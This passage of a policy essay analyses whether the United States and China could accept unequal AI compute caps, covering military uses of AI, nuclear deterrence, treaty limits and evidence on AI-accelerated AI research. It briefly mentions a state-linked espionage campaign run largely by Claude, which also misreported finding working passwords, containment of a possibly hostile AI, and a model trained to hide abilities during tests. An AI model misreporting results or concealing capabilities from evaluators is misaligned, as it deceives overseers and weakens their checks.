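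Δp can also be negative. Suppose Beijing expects a compute ratio of 20:1 without a deal and 10:1 with one, and thinks the lower ratio would cut the chance of successful American coercion from 12% to 8%. If successful coercion would mean a loss of 100 points for China, the cap reduces China's expected loss by 4 points, on top of its absolute gain, even though the United States remains far ahead.

For a cap that favours the rival, the added risk is roughly the product of three chances: that the extra compute produces a usable military capability, that the rival then tries to coerce with it, and that the attempt works. If these are 50%, 40% and 30%, the added risk is 6% and the cap worth 5 fails. Halving any one of them cuts the risk to 3%, and the cap passes. Whether a cap passes can therefore depend on how easily compute converts into military capability, which differs between uses.

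### Cyber operations

A state can turn compute into cyber power more directly than into most other kinds of power. An AI agent that can search software for flaws or break into a network runs on the same chips as a commercial coding assistant, so a state with more chips can run more of these agents at once.

How much a compute lead helps depends on the target. Suppose one state can make 100 independent attempts on a network and its rival 1,000. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first state gets in 63% of the time and the second almost always. If the chance is 10%, both are nearly certain to get in. If it is 0.001%, their chances are about 0.1% and 1%. The lead adds most against targets that are hard but not extremely hard. A better model would raise each attempt's chance of success, which might matter more than making more attempts.

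In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and the attackers broke into a few of the targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can do most of the work in a real espionage campaign. But the attackers used an American company's model running on that company's compute, so the American lead in chips did not stop them from using this capability.

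The American government draws a different lesson. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that attackers were already using these models. On this view, a cap that narrowed the lead would raise Δp for the United States.

Defenders can use compute too. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a contest for automated defence systems. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. Attackers also lose access when a victim notices and repairs the damage, so a cyberattack is usually better for spying or brief disruption than for coercing a country for months. A state can also prepare disruptive attacks without a lead in AI. In 2024, American agencies said that the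 Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

### Intelligence and targeting

Armed forces collect far more satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages than their analysts can study. With more compute, they can use AI models to process more of this material, combine it faster and identify possible targets.

The Pentagon's main system for this is Maven. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven in exercises had matched the targeting output of the 2003 Iraq campaign with about 20 people instead of 2,000. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the limit on its contract with Palantir, which supplies the software, to almost $1.3 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the January operation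 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish what Claude contributed, so it is better evidence of adoption than of military effect.

Cutting staff by 99% does not make an army a hundred times as strong, because a model can only find what a sensor has detected, and a commander can only hit as many targets as there are weapons for. War games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, suggested in 2023 that the United States would run out of long-range anti-ship missiles in less than a week of fighting over Taiwan. A commander with 500 missiles left would benefit from a list of 5,000 targets rather than 1,000 only if the longer list helped in choosing which ones to hit.

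Extra compute adds little to targeting beyond a certain point. China may reach that point with far fewer chips than the United States has, because a government can give its armed forces priority in using a small stock. The gap in military use could therefore be much smaller than 10:1 even if that is the ratio of compute between the two economies.

### Autonomous weapons

Drones that steer themselves are useful when an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. In a 2025 study of Ukraine for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

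This large effect requires very little compute. The drones carry small, cheap chips, and modest clusters are enough to train the models that recognise a vehicle or hold a course. A cap on large training runs would hardly affect them. A country could also match the improvement by building five times as many ordinary drones, and China is well placed to do that because it makes most of the world's small commercial drones.

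A large compute lead could matter more for coordinating thousands of drones, since developers can train such systems in simulated battles, which require a lot of compute. But the enemy will adapt with decoys, nets and guns, and developers will then need new data from the front as much as more chips. A shortage of factory capacity or battlefield experience is likely to limit this use before a shortage of compute does.

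### Faster weapons research

Research is the most open-ended use. AI systems could search for new materials, run simulations and design aircraft, sensors or missiles. A state with more compute could explore more designs at once. More compute can also speed up research on AI itself, so a small lead may grow.

Both countries' weapons laboratories have used supercomputers for decades, and the United States has begun to add the newest AI models. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, agreed in January 2025 to run OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Under a presidential order issued in November 2025, called the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department must connect its laboratories' computers and data in a single AI platform for science. These projects are evidence that the government expects a great deal from AI, but there is no public information on whether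 they have produced a better weapon.

Suppose a new missile takes ten years, with two for design, three for testing and five for building factories and producing it. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the programme still takes 8.2 years. If simulation also halves the testing time, it takes 6.7. Construction was also a problem for Sentinel, the American programme to replace land-based nuclear missiles. When the Pentagon announced in 2024 that the programme's estimated cost had risen by 81%, it blamed mainly the silos and launch centres.

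A rival would have years to notice and respond to a weapon that needed new factories. A discovery such as a new way to find submarines in existing sensor data would be more worrying, because a state could use it with equipment it already had. Nobody can say how likely such a discovery is, so cautious governments may give the possibility more weight than present evidence supports.

### Does nuclear deterrence settle the matter?

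In Powell's game, states stop worrying about relative gains when war would be destructive enough. Nuclear weapons seem to guarantee that it would be. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700 in its military stockpile. Even a few Chinese warheads on American cities would be a catastrophe, so Washington might gain little by attacking, even with a lead in compute.

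In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected far more capable AI to give its owner a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed states, partly because better sensors and analysis could locate mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines. An attacker that could find these weapons might destroy them before its enemy could use them.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy were more sceptical in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They pointed out that the attacker would need to be almost perfect against several different kinds of weapon at once, and that the defender could respond with better concealment and more missiles. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation had argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help the side that is hiding, by producing more convincing decoys and false signals.

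Some arithmetic supports the sceptics. If a country has 200 missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, about ten survive on average. At 99%, two survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is still 87%. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to rely on an estimate of its chance of success while risking retaliation against their cities.

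This calculation assumes that each missile survives or fails independently. The best objection from those who believe in a decisive advantage is that all 200 missiles might fail together if an attacker could disable the command system. Such an attack would be very difficult because states isolate these systems from public networks and keep backup channels. But a defender could not easily prove it impossible, and fear alone might lead the defender to build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner.

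Powell's work on nuclear crises also supports the sceptics. According to Fearon and colleagues, Powell concluded that the outcome depends largely on how much leaders value what is at stake, and therefore how much risk they will take, and that no military or technical method can guarantee success. If he is right, an American lead in compute would not settle a crisis over Taiwan in which Beijing cared more than Washington did.

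But nuclear weapons do not deter everything. A government is unlikely to risk its own destruction to punish the theft of files, a power cut or the harassment of ships, so a rival can use an advantage in such smaller attacks with less fear of nuclear retaliation. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. When both sides feel safer from nuclear war, they may feel freer to use force on a smaller scale.

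The test can include both kinds of coercion. Suppose a cap would give China an absolute gain of 5 but hold it further behind than it expected to be without one. Limited coercion would mean a loss of 50, and the cap raises the chance of that by 6 percentage points, for an expected loss of 3. A disarming strike would mean a loss of 1,000, and the cap raises the chance of that by 0.1 points, for an expected loss of 1. The total expected loss is 4, so China accepts. If Chinese planners think the cap raises the chance of a disarming strike by 0.5 points instead, the total is 8 and China refuses. The dispute over nuclear deterrence could therefore determine whether China accepts a cap, even if both camps agree that a disarming strike is very unlikely.

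The sceptics have the stronger case for the next few years, because finding and destroying a whole arsenal requires sensors and weapons that chips cannot replace. Their case is weaker if a cap is meant to last decades, or if one side's AI is far beyond its rival's. At today's ratio, China also has more reason to worry than the United States, because it has a smaller arsenal and much less compute.

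### The November 2026 understanding

The Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions is directly relevant to these uses. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent described the scope of the new understanding in two ways in the same interview, AsiaOne reported. He first said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target in the last seconds of flight would break the first rule but could comply with the second if a person had ordered the operation.

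"Involved" could also mean very little. If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and one officer works all 24 hours to approve them, each decision gets about 86 seconds. The officer might catch an obvious error but could not check the evidence. A foreign inspector would have trouble telling careful approval from a formality, since both can leave the same record of a person pressing a button.

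The understanding could reduce the risk of a war started by a machine's mistake, which would benefit both countries about equally. It does much less to prevent deliberate coercion. A human can order a cyberattack, choose targets from a list compiled by AI, or approve a weapon AI helped design, and the side with more compute keeps whatever advantage it has in each. Bessent made clear that the United States intends to keep that advantage. The H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and he thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own.

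## Caps set below a strategically decisive level

The danger of an unequal cap may depend on how much compute it allows as well as on the ratio. If compute adds little to a state's military power below some threshold and a great deal above it, a cap that kept both countries below the threshold could make even a 10:1 ratio tolerable.

### Two ways power could rise with compute

Imagine scoring the military power that each state gets from AI. In a steady case, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. In a threshold case, it adds only 2 points, but a state that reaches 1,000 units of compute gets another 40. With these invented numbers and a fixed ratio of 10:1, the American lead in power would be:

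| US compute / Chinese compute | Lead in the steady case | Lead in the threshold case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 / 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 / 100 | 10 | 42 |
| 10,000 / 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

Suppose China expects to catch up without a deal, so it attributes the whole American lead to the cap. Each point of that lead raises the chance of successful American coercion by one percentage point. China would lose 100 if coerced and gains 5 from the cap in other ways. In the steady case, China's expected loss from a 10:1 cap is 10 at every level, so it refuses even if the limits are low. In the threshold case, the loss is only 2 while the American limit stays below 1,000, so China accepts. The worst cap is 1,000 against 100, because the threshold then lies between the two countries. The bottom row makes the cap look safer than it is, because the United States would pass the threshold first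 and could use its advantage before China caught up.

Power might also rise by the same amount with every extra chip. A lower cap would then shrink the American lead in proportion, but there would be no obvious level at which to set it.

The real curve probably combines these cases. The side with more compute gains some advantage from cyber operations and targeting well below any threshold. People who expect a sharp rise mostly think that AI will take over AI research and then improve very fast. Patell and Guest (2026) share the sceptics' doubts that such rapid improvement would be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals. If they are right, a low cap could still prevent accidents, but it would do less to make a 10:1 ratio acceptable to China.

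### A limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them.

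Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the number of operations used in training, a rough substitute that inspectors can measure. Nobody knows how many operations would produce a dangerous model either, so they chose a cautious limit of 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. The gap leaves some room for better algorithms, which would let developers train more capable models within the limit.

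The cap of 10^24 FLOP was chosen to prevent human extinction. It would also reassure a rival only if AI does not become militarily decisive at a lower level. The evidence so far is encouraging, since developers have trained many models above 10^24 FLOP and none has let its owner disarm or dominate another major power.

### A ceiling on capability

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, limits what AI systems can do and has superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. From the early 2030s, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on capability together at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AIs are near the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on making more powerful ones safe.

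The plan's supporters chose this level because they think people could still contain such an AI if it turned out to be hostile. Guards would search everyone who left the data centre, slow network connections would keep the AI from copying itself out, and other AIs would monitor it. The supporters do not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence.

This ceiling is much closer to the suspected threshold than a limit of 10^24 operations. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's estimate that, without a deal, AI at the pause level would be only two months from superintelligence. A government that distrusted its rival would have to accept that the rival was always two months of unrestricted research away from superintelligence.

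### Why a fixed limit decays

Developers learn to do more with 10^24 operations over time, even if the limit stays fixed at that number. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and gave a range for that factor from a little under two to a little over five. Coding agents have since taken over much of the programming in AI research, so the current rate is probably higher. The table shows how many operations a developer using the starting year's methods would need to match a later run at the limit. The tenfold rate is an assumption for comparison.

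| Years after the start | Threefold improvement a year | Tenfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^29 |

If a decisive system would take 10^26 operations with the starting methods, the limit has a hundredfold margin. That margin lasts about four years at the threefold rate and two years at the tenfold rate. By the end of that period, an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations matches a run that the agreement banned at the start. Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller clusters over time. At the threefold rate, the draft's allowance of sixteen unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and less than one after three.

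Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Governments could anticipate steady progress and lower the cap in time, but they might get no warning of a jump.

The decay could be slower than the table suggests if many improvements work only in very large training runs. In the discussion of the plan after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a low cap would block many of these improvements as well as the large runs.

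Under the Institute's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the lower limit would lapse unless both Washington and Beijing approved it. A government gaining from better algorithms could therefore end the lower limit by withholding approval.

A limit on training compute also doesn't cover the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. Many models give better answers when given more time. If a hundred times more compute per answer made up for ten times less training, a company with millions of customers could not afford the extra compute, but a defence ministry with a few hundred important questions could. The limit would then restrain businesses more than armed forces. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft relies on large training runs remaining the main route to better AI. They also think governments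 would have to control a model's use once it could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research.

A ceiling on ability also does not limit how many copies of a permitted model a state can run. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described AIs at the pause level whose numbers double once or twice a year. After five years, there would be between 32 and about 1,000 times as many. Copies of one model share its blind spots and would still have to wait for tests and factories, so adding copies is a less certain way past the threshold than building a smarter model. But a country with a billion expert AIs might become decisively stronger even if each one stayed below the ceiling. A limit on ability therefore needs to be paired with a limit on chip stocks.

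More compute also shortens the time it takes to get from the ceiling to superintelligence. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that Plan A pauses software progress around 2030 while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state that broke the deal could also immediately use any published algorithms that the agreement had banned.

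Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments freeze hardware first and let software improve slowly. This would leave less spare compute for a cheater to exploit. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. Davidson is unsure which arrangement is safer, but argues that governments could add chips later far more easily than destroy them.

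The Institute's draft and Plan A respond to decay in opposite ways. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads to more capable general AI, so that the limit could last for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project expects any deal to break down eventually and wants to use the time it provides. It also expects secret projects to become more dangerous the longer a deal lasts. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the group calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project accepts that the choice depends heavily on how long a deal would hold, and it would favour a full halt if it thought the deal was stable and that more capable AIs would add little to safety research.

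Neither approach would work if someone discovered an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another participant in the same discussion objected that if both governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. The cap would then hold only if each government was too afraid of losing control of its own AI to run it.

### Believing that the rival is below the threshold

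Nobody knows where the threshold is, so a government has to allow for the possibility that a cap is too high. Chinese planners should compare that risk with the risk of having no deal. Suppose they put the loss from a decisive American advantage at 1,000, and the chance of one at 10% in an open race and 1% if the United States obeys the cap. The cap then reduces China's expected loss from 100 to 10. The remaining 10 is more than the 5 that China gains from the cap in other ways, but China is still better off than with no deal. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore a weak reason for China to refuse the cap. The United States has a stronger reason to refuse, because the cap lowers its own chance of crossing the threshold first.

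Each government must also believe that the other is complying. Patell and Guest study the harder problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had a decisive advantage. They exclude agreements to forgo such an advantage from their study, but their analysis of promises is a good argument for making one.

In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack first without knowing whether that state is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive state that promises restraint will keep its word only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 100 and the loss of reputation is 20, it will break the promise. Paying a large sum in advance does not prove good intentions, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid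 an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. Even a sincere government could lose office or change its mind once it had so much power.

A cap below the strategically decisive level reduces what a state could gain from coercion and leaves the penalty unchanged. If a state's AI let it gain only 10 from coercion instead of 100, the same reputational loss of 20 would be enough to restrain it.

The paper's closest measure to a cap is a guarantee that a country's AI lacks the abilities that would bring a decisive advantage. A rival would have to verify that known AI systems lack these abilities and that no other highly capable systems exist. Checking known systems requires tests that are still immature and could expose commercial secrets. Ruling out hidden systems requires inspectors to track large amounts of compute. A limit set in operations makes the first task easier, because inspectors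 only need to check how much calculation went into a model, not everything it can do. Plan A's inspectors would have to judge capability, and a state could train a model to hide some of its abilities during tests. Under either limit, a permitted model might still help scientists invent a weapon that works without AI.

Patell and Guest also suggest a kind of escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds something valuable as security. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The threat would be more serious under a cap, because the United States could not freely build replacements. It might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same time as its main target.

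Patell and Guest argue that a government unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only modest reassurance from such measures to decide against a preventive war. Signing a cap takes more confidence, because the government also gives up compute of its own.

### What a low limit gives up

A limit low enough to reassure a rival could also prevent most of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could permit larger training runs for safe purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

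Kokotajlo goes further, arguing that even AI frozen at today's capabilities would, over the next 20 years, change society as much as the internet did. This is plausible, since businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. But the objection still partly holds, because some treatments and inventions may need better AI than exists now, and people could die waiting for them under a cap.

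Plan A projects far larger gains, with the American economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and nations later limiting growth to one doubling a year. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found these economic projections much too optimistic but not crazy, and thought the plan could still work with much smaller gains.

If the projections are right, they weaken the case that Plan A's ceiling is strategically safe. As Astral Codex Ten points out, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow nine times as much as China's over ten years, and the United States could easily crush China. Plan A is meant to prevent this by confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Washington and Beijing would then have to agree on both how fast each economy may grow and what its AI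 may do.

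## How a small compute advantage can compound during a cap

A cap on chips leaves both countries free to look for better algorithms, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. The country with more compute can run more AI systems as researchers and more experiments, so it should find improvements sooner. Those improvements let it do more research on the same chips. A cap could therefore hold the hardware lead constant while the software lead grows.

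AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier work by the AI Futures Project, calls the extreme case a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves vastly within months or years, mainly because developers use compute more efficiently rather than because they have more.

### From compute to research pace

The simplest model leaves out the feedback:

research pace = constant × compute^e.

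The exponent e is the compute elasticity of research, roughly the percentage by which the pace of research rises when research compute rises by 1%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models how long a pause between rival AI powers can last, assumes that e is one half. At that value, a country needs four times the compute to double its pace.

Forethought reports the AI Futures Project's figure of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute. That figure implies a higher exponent, about 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5.

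| Compute ratio | Ratio of research pace, e = 0.5 | Ratio of research pace, e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1:1 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 2:1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10:1 | 3.2 | 5 |

Neither number is a measurement. A third number comes from a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research pace is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Kwa (2026) uses this formula in a research note for METR, which evaluates AI systems. With equal labour, a 10:1 compute ratio would give 2.8 times the pace.

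But AI labour also runs on chips. Ten times the chips would supply less than ten times the useful labour, because ten researchers working side by side achieve less than one researcher working ten times as fast. If useful labour grew in proportion to chips, the two powers would add up to 1, and ten times the chips would make the pace ten times as fast. If it grew only with the square root of the number of chips, the total power would be 0.45 + 0.55/2, or about 0.73, which is close to the AI Futures Project's figure.

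### When a lead settles and when it keeps growing

To add the feedback, let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a developer gets from each chip, and let C be the compute that the cap allows. Then

growth rate of A = constant × (A × C)^e ÷ A^d.

Research effort is A × C because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The power d measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With C fixed, each improvement speeds up the next one if e is larger than d, and progress slows down if d is larger.

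The returns parameter, r = e/d, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when steadily growing research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and if r is above 1, the larger workforce produces the next doubling in less time than the last one took.

Now suppose that the United States and China start with the same software and share nothing. When r is below 1, the leader runs into harder problems first, and its software lead stops growing when the two growth rates match. That happens at

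software lead = (compute ratio)^(r/(1 − r)).

At r = 0.5, a 2:1 compute ratio produces a twofold software lead and a 10:1 ratio produces a tenfold one, on top of the lead in chips. At r = 0.8, the same ratios eventually produce 16-fold and 10,000-fold software leads. At r = 1, the lead grows for as long as progress continues, and above 1 it also grows faster and faster.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that, once AI can automate AI research, efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching effective limits. The next table takes the low end of that range and shows the software lead when the leader's efficiency has risen a million-fold, with e at 0.5.

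| Returns parameter r | 1.1:1 compute | 2:1 compute | 10:1 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 9 | 740 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 57 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 35 | 9,900 | 230,000 |

A software lead of 57 would not make a country 57 times as powerful, for the same reasons that a compute lead does not produce a proportional gain in military strength. But the size of the software lead depends heavily on r. In the table, raising r from 0.5 to 2 at a 2:1 compute ratio changes the lead far more than raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 does at r = 0.5.

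In this model, the follower needs (compute ratio)^e times as much calendar time as the leader to reach any given level, whatever r is. If the leader needs 12 months, a follower with half the compute needs 17, and one with a tenth needs 38. At a ratio of 1.1:1, the follower arrives about 18 days after the leader. Whether that delay matters depends on what the leader can do in 18 days.

### Has the feedback begun?

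The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of the American developer Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

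The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this attribution. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence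 METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Capability depends on software and on training compute. If only software speeds up, doubling the overall rate requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
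2. Software research depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new rate takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is a factor of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this, but self-reports are weak evidence. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

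Kwa started from code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had filled half of a researcher's time, that increase would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8) and overall research about 1.8 times as fast. Both numbers would be lower if the code were more verbose or barely useful.

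A small pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems. Participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this good evidence that a better model speeds up research engineering, but the pilot covered only one task with a clear score and did not test choosing what to research.

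Anthropic's acceleration may also have a less dramatic explanation, a one-off gain from a training technique. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the industry's best scores to April 2024, roughly when developers began to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic gained from the same technique at least a year later. A one-off gain would be weak evidence about r.

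Public information alone might not show in time whether AI progress is still accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an observer who looks only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The case for continuing acceleration is stronger when the unreleased models are included. Under a cap, a rival government that could see only released models would have the same difficulty.

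### OpenAI's pretraining data

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The model's prediction error, called loss, can fall because of more compute or better methods. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

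This looks like much stronger evidence of feedback than a doubling at Anthropic, but the change in trend has another possible explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the human research accumulated in that time to a large stock of unused compute. That would produce a steep fall even without AI systems contributing to the research.

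The trend in broader capability indices did not break when the trend in OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) adds that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. The OpenAI data show that one input to capability has improved very quickly, but they are a poor guide to how much of that improvement feeds back into research.

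### How far compute limits automated research

All of this evidence comes from years when compute was growing fast. Kwa estimates that compute tripled each year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research input by a factor of 1.6 a year even if labour stays the same. A cap on chip stocks would remove that contribution. AI researchers might then produce more ideas than they had chips to test.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the recent figures already hide such a dependence. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute would double research, with compute accounting for 45% of the increase. After counting the added compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration,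 compared with METR's figure of 80%. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but training is only part of the compute a developer uses for research.

The formal estimates disagree even more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace research compute. In their baseline model, labour replaces compute easily, so AI research could accelerate without more chips. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they found almost no substitution, so extra labour would achieve little without extra compute. The answer depends on which model is used, and they had limited data on research compute and wages.

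Experiments are one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour, data, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains new models. Human labour could remain a bottleneck for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between software that lets each chip do more research and software that takes over tasks previously only humans could do. In its model, humans always keep some tasks, and these complement the automated ones, so getting more research from each chip brings smaller and smaller gains unless AI also takes over more of the human tasks.

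A shortage of experiments weakens the feedback from better software to faster research. Suppose experiments have a weight of 45% in research, as in Greenblatt's formula, and better software does not reduce the compute they need. Only the remaining 55% of research effort then benefits from better software, so the returns parameter falls from r to 0.55 × r. Runaway growth would require r to be above about 1.8 instead of 1.

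This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but the compute ratio still matters because the country with more chips runs more experiments. In the boundary case of r = 1, a country with twice the compute would keep a twofold lead in software even under a complete bottleneck. The lead would not grow further, which benefits the weaker side.

A cap could let compute grow, as Plan A would. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that if a lack of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra compute could make one possible when the deal broke down.

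### What shrinks a lead

Diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower, is probably the strongest force against compounding. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan fitted this figure to a scenario rather than measuring it, but it illustrates how a country can keep up with much less research of its own.

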